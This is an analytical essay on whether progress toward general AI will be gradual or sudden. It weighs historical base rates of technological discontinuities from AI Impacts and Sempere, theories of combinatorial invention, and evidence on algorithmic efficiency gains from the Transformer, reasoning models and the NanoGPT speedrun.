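Bensinger could not see why there would be a general law that the first version of a technology has little effect, because physics does not refer to what people find important. He imagined a forecaster in 1800 who learns from an alien that entirely new physics will let people build bombs that can destroy a city, and who must estimate how likely the first such bomb is to also ignite the atmosphere and destroy the Earth. Bensinger thought the history of boat and building sizes would be almost worthless for this estimate, and that even very uncertain physics would be a better guide.

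Shah described two ways a forecaster could react to finding that immediate large effects are rare in many fields. One is to decide that each field has its own facts, so nothing carries over to other fields. The other is to suppose that the pattern has some unknown cause and expect it to continue until there is a reason to think otherwise. Shah thought the second was perfectly reasonable.

His example was a random sentence generator that produces the claim that Alice, a real person somewhere in the United States, has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. Someone who knows nothing else about Alice should give this a probability below 10%. If Alice loves Halloween, the probability goes up, and if she runs a haunted house every year, it goes up a lot. The first estimate relies only on the fact that most people don't have hidden skeletons, and doesn't require a theory of how other people's homes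 affect Alice's.

Shah would start from a base rate for the bomb too. If one technology in 20 had made a comparable jump, he would begin at 5%, then raise his estimate a lot on learning that the bomb used new physics. He also started at about 5% for AI, but he knew of no detail that should change his estimate much, because he expected AGI to be ordinary AI on a larger scale. Bensinger answered that humans are already an example of general intelligence, and that they took over the world. He compared Shah's approach to walking into a bookshop and worrying that it won't have a particular book because most shops don't sell books.

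Bensinger accepted that Shah's kind of argument was valid but doubted that it carried much weight. Most of their disagreement is therefore about whether general intelligence works by a mechanism that current AI lacks. Someone who isn't sure should use both estimates. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of such a mechanism, puts the chance of a jump at 50% if it exists, and otherwise uses Shah's 5%. The overall probability is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 19%. The history of technology still matters in this calculation, but the 30% matters more and can't be estimated from cases like ships and bridges.

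Ngo thought Bensinger was underrating history, from which we can learn three things. The first is what different fields have in common, and here Ngo found Bensinger's objection fairly compelling. The second is how people make discoveries. If great leaps of insight are rare, and one path to AGI needs a leap while another doesn't, people are more likely to take the one that doesn't. The third is what biases forecasters have, such as a habit of overestimating how different a new technology is from the old one.

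Bensinger replied that none of this would help anyone estimate how powerful a nuclear bomb would be. That is true, but Ngo's point about insight is about which route people will find, and a forecaster needs to know that as well as how powerful the result will be.

Yudkowsky thought this style of reasoning failed in practice. He said Steve Jobs could not find anyone 90% as good as himself to take over Apple, though there are billions of people and Apple could pay almost anything. He argued that anyone who expects every leading AI project to have a close runner-up should also have expected Jobs to find a successor easily. Ngo asked for evidence that Jobs had looked hard for anyone other than Tim Cook, and Yudkowsky could offer only his memory of a conversation.

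Shulman had a better answer. Data on incomes, abilities and company sizes already imply that very few people are near the top on several traits at once. Based on similar data on innovation, he expected the leader in a new technology to be months to a few years ahead. This is an estimate of the usual gap, so it doesn't require every gap to be small.

### Secrets and start-ups

Thiel's idea of a secret suggests why a common process might fail. He sorts truths into conventions that everyone accepts, mysteries that nobody can solve, and secrets that people could find out with effort, according to Chicago Booth's *Peter Thiel on Entrepreneurship*. *Thiel on secrets and indefiniteness* collects excerpts from his 2014 book *Zero to One*. In them, Thiel argues that people stop looking for secrets because schools reward small steps, people fear being wrong alone, and those with the most freedom to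 explore are already comfortable. Anyone with a bold idea also suspects that, among billions of competitors, somebody cleverer must have tried it. Thiel thinks people who don't believe in secrets end up trusting markets too much, and he cites the internet and housing bubbles.

If he is right, a valuable idea can go undiscovered in a busy field because most people there assume it can't exist. Bensinger added that even a perfectly efficient market can only use what somebody knows, so a discovery about physics or computation can still be unexpected.

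Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was troubled by how many other claims this reasoning would support. If he gave a sudden jump in AI more than a 5% chance because it depended on unknown facts about the world, he didn't see how to avoid doing the same for countless start-ups. They also promise to revolutionise their industries, often plausibly, and their success also depends on facts that outsiders don't know. Thiel had made a fortune as an investor, but Karnofsky knew of no company Thiel had backed in a physical industry that had come close to its grandest vision. Some had made money by doing something far less exciting.

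Karnofsky did not apply this objection to the claim that AI might take over the world, because he thought there were good reasons to single out AI in that case. Human minds show that general intelligence is possible and very powerful, but not that engineers will build it in one step. So on the question of suddenness, AI is in much the same position as the start-ups.

### How AI Impacts measured jumps

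The largest attempt to find the base rate of abrupt progress is the AI Impacts project on historical trends (AI Impacts, 2019). Its researchers gathered around ninety suggested cases by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs showing abrupt change. They then looked for records on specific metrics and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas.

For each new record, a researcher judged the shape of the previous trend and when it began, then calculated the average rate of progress over that period. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the new progress would have taken at that rate, minus the years that actually passed. The project calls a jump of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large. A jump is *robust* if the researcher also judged that it clearly departed from an established trend. Jumps that only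 make up for lost time do not count, so if a record stands still for a century and then rises by a century's worth of expected progress in one day, the discontinuity is zero.

In 1942 a German V-2 rocket reached 85,000 metres, 42,700 metres higher than the shells of the Paris Gun had reached in 1918. The altitude record had risen from 2,700 metres for a hydrogen balloon in 1783 to 42,300 metres in 1918, or about 293 metres a year. At that rate the V-2's gain would have taken about 146 years, but it took 24, which put the rocket about 122 years ahead of the trend. *Historic trends in altitude* (AI Impacts, 2018) gives a similar figure of 120 years.

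If altitude had instead grown by a constant percentage between 1783 and 1918, the same gain would have taken 34 years, and the rocket would have been only ten years early. The project does not count the V-2 among its robust cases. The history is also smoother if we count only altitudes that people reached. On that measure, AI Impacts (2022) found one jump of more than ten years since 1800, which was Yuri Gagarin's flight in 1961, at 23 years.

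Ten events produced large robust discontinuities. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, went through them and suggested reasons for most.

| Event | Record | Size in years | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 | The start of a burst of pyramid building |
| Great Eastern, 1858 | Largest ship | About 400 | The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel wanted a giant ship |
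| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 | A cable replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 | A working cable replaced one that had failed |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Germany wanted to frighten Paris and accepted poor accuracy |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 | Aeroplanes were fast before they could fly that far |
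| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 | A new theory of bridge design and a very busy crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power for a given weight of explosive | About 7,000 | New physics, huge spending and a threshold |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | A missile must be very fast to fly that far |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 | A new class of materials |

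We can learn little about engineering from several of these jumps. The Paris Gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone wanted one. The first telegraph took 16 hours to send a message of 98 words, so a ship would have been quicker for anything longer than about 1,400 words. Brunel's ship was an expensive failure, and the best explanation Grace found for its size was that Brunel thought it a good idea.

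The transatlantic flight and the missile are more interesting because someone watching the right trend could have predicted them. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed did not count towards the Atlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners. If the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Rockets were also improving faster than aeroplanes, and any rocket that could cross the ocean had to travel at thousands of miles an hour. Grace thinks a forecaster who had noticed this could have predicted the jump. Similarly, one of an AI's abilities could improve for years with no visible effect until another reaches the level that a job requires.

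Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust discontinuity. These discontinuities accounted for about 14% of the total progress in an average trend. But the researchers looked for abrupt cases, so they treat 32% as a loose upper limit on the rate for similar technologies. They also did no formal sampling, and one person made many of the judgments about which trends were clear. Grace would be surprised if further checking added or removed more than three of the ten events, but such checking would not correct for how the researchers chose the trends.

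The jumps were concentrated in trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as a ship's size or a gun's rate of fire. Counting smaller and less certain discontinuities, these 16 trends averaged 4.6 each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. If the same is true of AI, sudden changes should be more common in narrow abilities than in overall usefulness. The two AI trends in the collection, chess and image recognition, had no discontinuities of ten years or more, but two trends are far too few to show much.

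### Poor first versions

Rick Korzekwa, who worked on the AI Impacts data, also noticed in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022) that the first version of a major technology almost always has very little practical value. The first ship to cross the Atlantic by steam was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic ended in a crash landing. The first laser was too dim to photograph well enough for publication. Korzekwa thinks this happens because inventors who want to reach a milestone give up everything the milestone doesn't require.

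Progress is often much faster after a breakthrough. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, and about every six months for more than 15 years after the laser appeared. Grace found that in 14 of the 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, at least one of the changes coincided with a discontinuity. So a poor first version is little reason to expect years of slow progress.

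Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception to the rule about first versions. Korzekwa blames the scarcity of the materials and the pressure to build a usable weapon quickly, which left little room for cheap experiments. Lasers also had an enormous physical advantage over older light sources, but their inventors could build a useless one first and then improve it. The pattern may therefore depend on how cheaply people can experiment. If a government, for example, made a very expensive attempt at a new kind of AI, the first version could already be dangerous. Most of Korzekwa's examples began as candidates for discontinuities, and he thinks there is about a 50% chance that at least one of his patterns is mostly wrong.

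### A less selective count

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid selection bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors were presumably not looking for discontinuities. He read about each technology and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the list. He then guessed that a third of those 12, or 8% of the list, would pass AI Impacts' test for large robust discontinuities.

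A comparison with the AI Impacts cases suggests that Sempere's guess was reasonable. AI Impacts had also examined seven of the technologies that he thought had plausibly jumped, and had confirmed three. If the same fraction of his 12 were confirmed, the rate would be about 10%. But both numbers are small, and Sempere worried that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many.

Shah accepted 24% as a reasonable figure for a big discontinuity somewhere in a field's history, although he disputed several cases. He argued, for example, that a jump in petroleum use shows only that a better fuel replaced a worse one. Sempere had also counted the transistor as a discontinuity, partly because of the MOSFET, the type that later made tiny chips possible. But data collected by the economist William Nordhaus show that computation per dollar kept growing at almost the same rate when engineers invented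 the MOSFET in 1959.

For AI, Shah gave four reasons to go much lower than 24%:

- The jump would have to come around the time AI reaches human level, and a jump at any other point in AI's history would not count.
- Many people have worked on AI for decades, so they have probably found most of the easy improvements.
- Nobody can point to a likely cause. Nuclear weapons and spaceflight seem to have been predictable from physics, though Shah allowed that this might be hindsight.
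- The jump in question is far larger than most on Sempere's list.

Together these would lower his probability to well below 5%, before allowing for the chance that his whole approach was wrong. He gave a higher probability to smaller jumps, such as the world economy doubling in one year before it has ever doubled in four.

The first reason, that the estimates cover different lengths of time, accounts for much of the difference between Shah's estimate of less than 5% and Sempere's of about 30%. Sempere's figure, which he adjusted upward for AI, is the chance that AI ever has a large robust discontinuity. If AI is the kind of field that has them, they occur at a rate of perhaps 2% a year. The overall chance of one within any particular five years is then 0.3 × (1 − 0.98⁵), or about 3%.

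Shah's third reason is the weakest of the four. Many scientists doubted that uranium could make a usable bomb until shortly before governments began to build one, and Korzekwa found that experts usually disagree about what will work right up to a major advance. If AI researchers can't name what would cause a jump, that is only modest evidence that there won't be one.

### New technologies from old ones

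Fields are also connected by shared methods. In *Where Darwin doesn't fit*, the economist W. Brian Arthur argues that new technologies come from combinations of older ones. His example is satellite navigation, which combines satellites, atomic clocks, radio transmitters and receivers, and computer chips. Even using a newly discovered effect requires existing tools. Radar relies on metal objects reflecting radio waves, but engineers needed radio equipment to exploit this.

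Arthur and his colleague Wolfgang Polak tested the idea in a simulation. They gave a computer one simple logic circuit and let it wire copies together at random. Whenever a new circuit performed a function on a list of useful ones, it became a component for later attempts. After about a quarter of a million steps, the computer had built complicated circuits, including one that added two eight-digit binary numbers. When Arthur and Polak removed the simple functions from the list, the complicated circuits never appeared.

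The simulation supports part of the case for gradual progress, since a complex invention needs simpler useful ones before it. But the simpler inventions can come from other fields and serve other purposes. Arthur points out that engineers arrived at the jet engine by combining compressors and gas turbines, not by steadily improving the piston engine. Someone who followed only the trend in piston engines would have been surprised by the jet engine, even though all of its parts had a history.

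One new component can also change several fields. Around 1906 Lee de Forest added a third electrode to a vacuum tube to try to detect radio signals better. Arthur's *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?* describes how engineers then combined this tube, the triode, with other parts to make amplifiers and the transmitters behind radio broadcasting. The triode could also work as a switch, and engineers could build a computer from enough of these switches. This took about four decades, because each use needed its own circuits and inventors.

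Patents provide some evidence that combination is the usual way to invent. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) studied American patents from 1790 to 2010 and the codes that examiners use to classify what is new in each. About 77% of the patents had at least two codes, and the share with only one fell from nearly half in the 19th century to about 12% by the end of the period. New codes appeared almost as quickly as patents until about 1870 and much more slowly after that, but new combinations of codes kept appearing at a steady rate of about six for every ten patents. About 161,000 codes can form some 13 billion pairs, so inventors will not run out soon, though most pairs would be useless.

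The value of inventions may not grow steadily even if new combinations appear at a steady rate, because a patent count gives the triode the same weight as a slightly better bottle opener. Patent examiners reclassify old patents whenever they create a new code, which may make new components look older than they are and exaggerate the slowdown after 1870. Youn and colleagues give good evidence that inventors in every field reuse components, but almost none about how often a component as important as the triode appears.

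### One toolkit in many fields

Neural networks look like a component of that kind. DeepMind's AlphaGo used them to suggest moves in Go and evaluate positions, AlphaFold 2 used them to predict the shapes of proteins, and language models use them to predict text. In all three cases, developers trained large networks by gradient descent on chips that do many calculations at once. The fields also shared ideas. AlphaFold 2 relied heavily on attention, a method for finding which parts of a network's input are relevant to each other. Attention came from research on machine translation and is the central idea of the Transformer.

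This is good evidence that breakthroughs in AI share methods, but each success also needed work specific to its problem. AlphaGo combined its networks with a search through possible continuations. AlphaFold 2 needed decades of experimental results, and it compared each protein with related ones from other species. A list of famous successes also overstates how widely these methods work, for the same reason that AI Impacts' list overstates how often technologies jump.

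By 2026 people no longer had to build a new system for every field. That year general models solved open problems across mathematics and computer science, the most famous being the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November with the company's model Claude. According to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge built on the work of Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 proved an easier counterpart of the hypothesis in a field that resembles the study of whole numbers. Stepanov's proof used a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced that technique with a series of transformations, and Claude calculated how many the proof needed.

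The proof fits Arthur's account very well, since it joins an old method to a new component. It fits less well with the idea that busy fields have no secrets left. Mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, and Stepanov's method had been public for 57 of them. But perhaps nobody could have finished the proof without AI. The computer-checked version had 17 million lines, and Alpöge said that a machine-written draft in ordinary mathematical language ran to more than 250,000 pages. The main change in 2026 was in who was searching, and it affected other problems at the same time.

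The proof surprised experts. A month earlier, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had suggested that people and AI together might manage it by 2050, according to the Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. The 24 years between the proof and Tao's date are not a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense, because an expert's guess is not a trend. A single problem is either solved or unsolved, so its solution always looks sudden. The pretraining losses that OpenAI published fell in much smaller steps, though they fell faster in 2026. A modest improvement in a general model can therefore produce many results at once in fields that people had thought of as separate. Forecasters who count each of those results as an independent breakthrough will overestimate how many jumps there have been.

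The results also suggest that no developer was far ahead in mathematics. In September 2026 Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers showing that certain equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The same day, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a forced version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about such equations. Alpöge later wrote that he had realized from OpenAI's earlier work that Navier–Stokes "was going to fall". This fits Shulman's expectation of short leads much better than the idea of a lone inventor with a secret, though one pair of results in one subject is weak evidence about the next major idea in AI.

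Sempere noted that his rates might apply only while people are doing the research, and the same is true of AI Impacts' rates. If AI made research ten times as fast, one year would bring as much progress as the previous ten. AI Impacts' measure could count that year as a nine-year discontinuity, even if the progress consisted of hundreds of small advances.

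## How many ways are there to improve AI, and how much does each add?

When there are more ways to improve AI, good luck on some offsets more of the bad luck on others over a year, which makes progress easier to forecast.

### Adding the pieces up, or needing all of them

In the additive model, a year's progress is the sum of *N* independent advances. Suppose their sizes have a mean of *m* and a standard deviation that is also *m*. The expected total is *N* × *m*. Because the squares of the standard deviations add, the total has a standard deviation of √*N* × *m*, which is 1/√*N* of the expected total. The total therefore typically varies by about 10% with 100 advances a year and by about 50% with four.

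AI researchers mostly measure improvements as gains in efficiency, and these gains multiply. If one change gives the same result with half the computation and another does it with a third, the two together need a sixth. The model still works, because the logarithms of the gains add. On that scale, a tenfold gain equals about 13 gains of 1.2×. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes quotes Amodei as saying that companies find gains of about 1.2× frequently, 2× sometimes and 10× every once in a while.

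The 1/√*N* rule fails when a few advances are much larger than the rest. Suppose that 999 advances in 1,000 are worth one unit each and the other is worth 1,000. A field that makes 100 advances a year will gain exactly 100 units in about nine years out of ten, and about 1,100 in the tenth. A forecaster who watched the field for five years would probably see the same gain every year.

Shared causes also weaken the averaging. If every pair of the 100 advances has a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because they all depend on the same chips, the spread rises from 10% to 33%. Adding more advances then barely reduces the spread, which can't fall below about 32%.

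In the conjunctive model, nothing works until all *K* pieces are in place. A reader of Hanson's blog gave the first atomic bomb as an example. It required many improvements, and none increased the largest possible nuclear explosion until together they raised it from zero to 22 kilotons. In this model, adding pieces delays the jump but doesn't make progress smoother. Suppose there are 20 pieces, people search for all of them at once, and each turns up at a random time, after ten years on average. On average, finding them all takes about 36 years, with only one piece missing for the last ten.

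Experiments can help show which model fits AI better. If two improvements are useless without each other, together they should yield much more than the product of their separate gains. If they are independent, they should yield exactly the product, and if they partly solve the same problem, they should yield less than the product.

### Where language models gained their efficiency

Gundlach and colleagues changed the components of a small language model one at a time and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss. They compared the results with an LSTM, the leading language model architecture before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate efficiency gains gives 21.7×, but all the changes together gave only 7.9×.

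Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried every combination of seven model recipes and seven public collections of text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. A sum of one number for the recipe and one for the text explained 88% of the variation in scores. At the largest scale they tried, better text made training 12× more efficient and better recipes made it 3.7× more efficient. The two together made it about 15× more efficient over the six years (1.57× a year), less than the 44× that multiplying the separate gains would give.

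In both studies the gains overlapped, the opposite of what the conjunctive model predicts. But both teams varied parts of designs that already worked, so their experiments would not reveal a missing piece without which everything else is useless.

Patel and Han also think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible. As networks and clusters grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory, and any such problem can ruin a run. Developers therefore have to solve every problem that arises at a given scale. They can still progress gradually if the problems appear one at a time, since solving each one lets them train a somewhat larger model.

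Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023 better algorithms had made training about 3,360× more efficient than with an LSTM, and that a few advances produced most of this gain. The Transformer accounts for 352× of it, or 72% on a logarithmic scale. Chinchilla scaling, which corrected how developers divided computation between a larger network and more text, added another 3.7×. All the other advances they counted together gave about 2.6×. They conclude that progress was more "punctuated" than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture.

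The Transformer's advantage also grew with scale. In their experiments, it needed 7.9× less computation than an LSTM to reach one level of loss and 29× less to reach a lower one. They estimate a gain of about 77× at the amounts of computation developers used in 2017. Much of what looked like algorithmic progress after that may have come from using the Transformer with more computation.

This makes the rate of progress depend on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of models that have the same design but use more and more computation. The models' algorithms seem to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but they don't improve at all compared with an ordinary Transformer.

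Researchers usually suppose that ability is *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computation used in training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme alternative, min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, in which algorithms better than the computation can support add nothing. If *A* is 100 and *T* is 10, ability is 100, and improving *A* to 1,000 changes nothing. Raising *T* to 100 instead takes ability to 10,000. Someone using the usual formula would attribute part of that gain to tenfold better algorithms, although the algorithms had not changed. If AI is like this, automated researchers who found much better algorithms would still have to wait for more chips to benefit from them. The paper also suggests another explanation, that researchers developed algorithms that suit large scales because computation was growing.

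All this evidence comes from very small models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the Transformer and LSTM results must be extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude, and the answer depends heavily on the slope. Gundlach and colleagues also say that researchers have done little work on how best to scale LSTMs, so the Transformer's advantage may be smaller than it looks. Their total is still 6.5× smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000×.

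Better data may explain some of the gap. Epoch AI guesses in its newsletter that better software of all kinds, including data, reduces the computation needed for a given ability by about 10× a year (range 2× to 50×). At 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two designs don't look different enough to explain that. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data explains most of these gains. Developers filter web pages, pay experts to write examples, and train small models on the output of larger ones. One early model trained this way kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of its training computation.

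There are many ways to improve data, and some of them will run out. Patel and Han note that nobody can keep filtering the same web pages forever, though they did not test how far AI-written text can add to the supply. Byrnes also sees a limit to engineering for particular hardware, because a developer can't use more than 100% of a chip. Much of that work only keeps a growing cluster as efficient as the last one, so it may be essential without increasing measured efficiency.

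### A contest with a complete record

The best public record of small improvements is the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants try to train a language model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss on eight graphics chips as quickly as possible. In April, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, went through all 77 records that 36 people had set since May 2024. Together, the records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 86 seconds, a factor of 31, though the average record was only about 4.6% faster than the one before.

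The early steps were larger. According to *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), one record cut the time from 22.3 minutes to 15.2 with four changes to the architecture. Another cut it from 31.4 minutes to 24.9 with Muon, a new procedure for adjusting a network's parameters that developers later used in much larger models. Installing a newer version of the PyTorch programming library saved more than a minute. On a logarithmic scale, the first nine improvements account for half of the progress, but the largest of them accounts for only about 11%.

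METR found that shallow and moderate changes gave about 21× of the 31× improvement, and deeper ideas gave a further 1.5× or so. Techniques that contestants took unchanged from elsewhere gave 6.7×, adapted ones gave 3×, and ideas that originated in the contest gave 1.6×. Much of the early progress was therefore catching up with published research. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) spreads the improvement over the seven years since GPT-2, which gives about 1.6× a year.

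In July, METR (2026) reported that the average gain per record had stayed steady since January 2025. The contest fits the additive model very well, but its rules exclude the kind of advance Gundlach and colleagues think mattered most. Every entry must be about the same size and reach the same loss, so a change that helps only in much larger models can't set a record. Gundlach found that the records did not depend strongly on scale, though a few tricks probably work only at this size. He took the modest gains from most records as support for a "great-algorithms view", in which a few important ideas drive progress and the rest add little. If such ideas arrive once or twice a decade, a contest that began in 2024 is too recent to contradict him.

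### Models that reason at length

A new way to improve AI emerged in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. OpenAI had trained it to work through a problem at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that an ordinary model would have needed about 10× as much pretraining computation to match such a system's benchmark scores, though individual estimates ranged from 1× to 100×. The extra training probably used less than 20% more computation. On those benchmarks, the gain may have been larger than the gain from the Transformer architecture. About 10% of the benchmarks in a wider set showed essentially no improvement.

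In 2021 Christiano said he would soon be very surprised by a clever idea that helped as much as quadrupling the computation. Epoch AI's comparison of Claude models suggests that the 10× gain came about equally from the training and the longer thinking, or roughly 3× each. Longer thinking uses extra computation every time the model runs. Whether this gain counts against Christiano and for Yudkowsky depends on whether the longer thinking is part of the idea.

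The table compares the sizes of these advances, using estimates from METR, Gundlach and colleagues, and Epoch AI. The last column shows how long the computation behind leading models would take to grow by the same factor at 4.1× a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use. The comparison is rough because some estimates hold loss fixed and others use benchmark scores.

| Advance | Gain in efficiency | Equivalent growth in computation |
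|---|---|---|
| Average NanoGPT record | 1.05× | 12 days |
| Mixture of experts, in which only part of a network runs for each piece of text | About 2× | 6 months |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 11 months |
| Reasoning models | About 10× | 20 months |
| Transformer, at the scale of 2017 | 77× | 3 years |
| Transformer, at the scale of 2023 | 352× | 4 years |

Even the Transformer falls well short of the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity. It would fall even further short if the comparison included ordinary algorithmic progress as well as computation.

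Reasoning models sped up AI progress more than they raised ability in a single jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and tested how well each predicted later results. On three measures, two straight lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for the others. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. A single line fitted best on the fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems that models must solve in five attempts without outside tools. The first three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers can easily reward correct ones.

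On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 130 in June 2024, and o1-mini, released alongside o1-preview, scored about 137 three months later. Since then the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, against 6 for ordinary models. The initial jump of roughly 7 points equaled about a year of progress at the slower rate. But a forecaster who kept extrapolating the slower rate would be another 16 points too low after two years, which is nearly three more years of progress at that rate.

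Reasoning may not have caused the whole change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration in its index to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. It dates a similar change in METR's time horizons, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, to October. But *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post, dates the start of the faster trend to February or March and notes that several non-reasoning models already fit it. Epoch AI accepts that developers changed several things within a few months, including how much reinforcement learning they used, so several paths may have sped up at once.

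The timing does make sense if reasoning required a good enough model. Millidge pointed out that reinforcement learning works only if a model sometimes succeeds, since otherwise there is nothing to reward. Suppose developers let a model try each problem 100 times. If it has a 0.01% chance of success on each attempt, it will solve about 1% of the problems at least once. With a 1% chance it will solve about 63%, and with a 5% chance more than 99%. Gradual progress in pretraining can therefore make reinforcement learning a workable way to improve AI quite suddenly.

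The new path did not give its discoverer a lasting lead. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year. Since February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times and the median model has kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The jumps have been smaller than GPT-4's.

In 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* warned that progress from reasoning training might soon slow down. Developers were increasing the computation for reasoning training about tenfold every few months, and within a year it could catch up with the total computation they could afford. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total, about 4× a year. Overall AI progress did not slow in 2026, but pretraining sped up that year, so we can't tell from overall progress whether gains from reasoning training slowed.

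### Hanson's citation test

Yudkowsky took AlphaGo's self-taught successor as evidence that AI research comes in large lumps. Hanson replied that one big advance, like one big earthquake, should barely change our estimate of how often big advances happen, though two in a row would count for more. He also proposed testing the claim with citations. If a few advances in machine learning matter far more than the rest, a few papers should collect a larger share of citations than in other fields. He expected recent machine learning to look much like other fields.

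In *Universality of citation distributions* (2008), Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. The results for different fields fell on nearly the same curve, a lognormal, which is a bell curve in the logarithm of the number. The logarithm had a variance of about 1.3, which means the top 1% of papers receive about 12% of all citations. Their computer science category, 704 papers on cybernetics from 1999, also had a variance of 1.3. If machine learning had a variance of 4, its top 1% would receive about 37%.

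If the sizes of advances followed the 2008 curve, progress could still be fairly steady. The relative spread for 100 independent advances would be about 16% instead of 10%.

Later work weakened the claim that the curve is universal. *Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011) found that many fields have fairly similar distributions, but with quite a few exceptions. *Universality of citation distributions and its explanation* (2020) describes the shape as nearly universal, except in fields where many papers get no citations. According to *Science of science* (2022), a review, Radicchi and Castellano made nearly all fields match by also raising the citation numbers to a power. That method doesn't work for Hanson's test, because the power changes the spread he wanted to compare.

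The 2008 and 2011 comparisons came before AlexNet, so they can't show whether modern machine learning is an exception. Even a clear answer would be hard to interpret, because researchers are more likely to cite papers that already have many citations. This habit could give different fields similar citation curves even if their discoveries differ in size. Hanson also conceded that citations might reflect only an advance's rank within its field, though he thought this unlikely, and suggested looking at the value of patents too.

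Gundlach and colleagues measured the sizes of advances more directly, and estimated that one architecture gave 72% of the gains. They looked at only a handful of advances in one kind of model, but their estimates are better evidence about lumpiness in AI than citations are, and they favour Yudkowsky's view. The NanoGPT records favour Hanson's, at least for the work between major changes.

### Are large insights still missing?

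Soares summed up the 2021 debate as a disagreement about whether researchers already have the insights that AGI requires. In his account, Christiano thinks they have basically all the fundamental ones and that the rest is painstaking scaling. On this view, AlexNet was like the Wright brothers' aeroplane, and the field is now slowly turning it into something like commercial aviation. Yudkowsky thinks large insights are still missing and that progress will be quick once somebody finds them.

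Yudkowsky later guessed that superintelligence was "zero to two" breakthroughs the size of the Transformer away. Current systems already know more than any person and work much faster. If they lack one piece of general intelligence, the first system to have it could start with both advantages, as in the conjunctive model. They will probably become general gradually if nothing is missing.

The abilities that current designs showed in 2026 fit Christiano's side better than Yudkowsky's. Language models solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they still learn by predicting text and then by reinforcement learning. Developers did not have every useful idea in 2021, since reasoning was an important later addition. But reasoning built on existing models, and rival developers soon had it too.

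The best evidence for Yudkowsky's side is the weaknesses that remain, especially that models show little sign of learning from experience as people do. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate on LessWrong, one participant argues that a very strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, and that evolution found them through an enormously rich search. The participant also asks why we should expect AI to keep becoming more creative just because it has so far. New mathematical proofs partly answer this, since they extend the trend, but they don't show that the same methods will teach a model to learn a new job.

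Even if a large insight is missing, discovering it may not cause a visible jump. Suppose the advantage of a new design doubles with every tenfold increase in computation, and the old and new designs perform equally well at some small scale. If developers switch at that scale, performance won't jump, but it will improve faster from then on. If nobody thinks of the new design until computation has grown a thousandfold, switching brings an immediate 8× gain. The Transformer and reasoning models both look like late switches of this kind, with a jump followed by faster progress.

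Commercial pressure can also hide a change of design. The first version of a new design is usually poor, so people tinker with it until it is slightly better than the mature product. Customers switch at about that point, so the performance of the best available product improves fairly smoothly even though the product now works in a completely different way.

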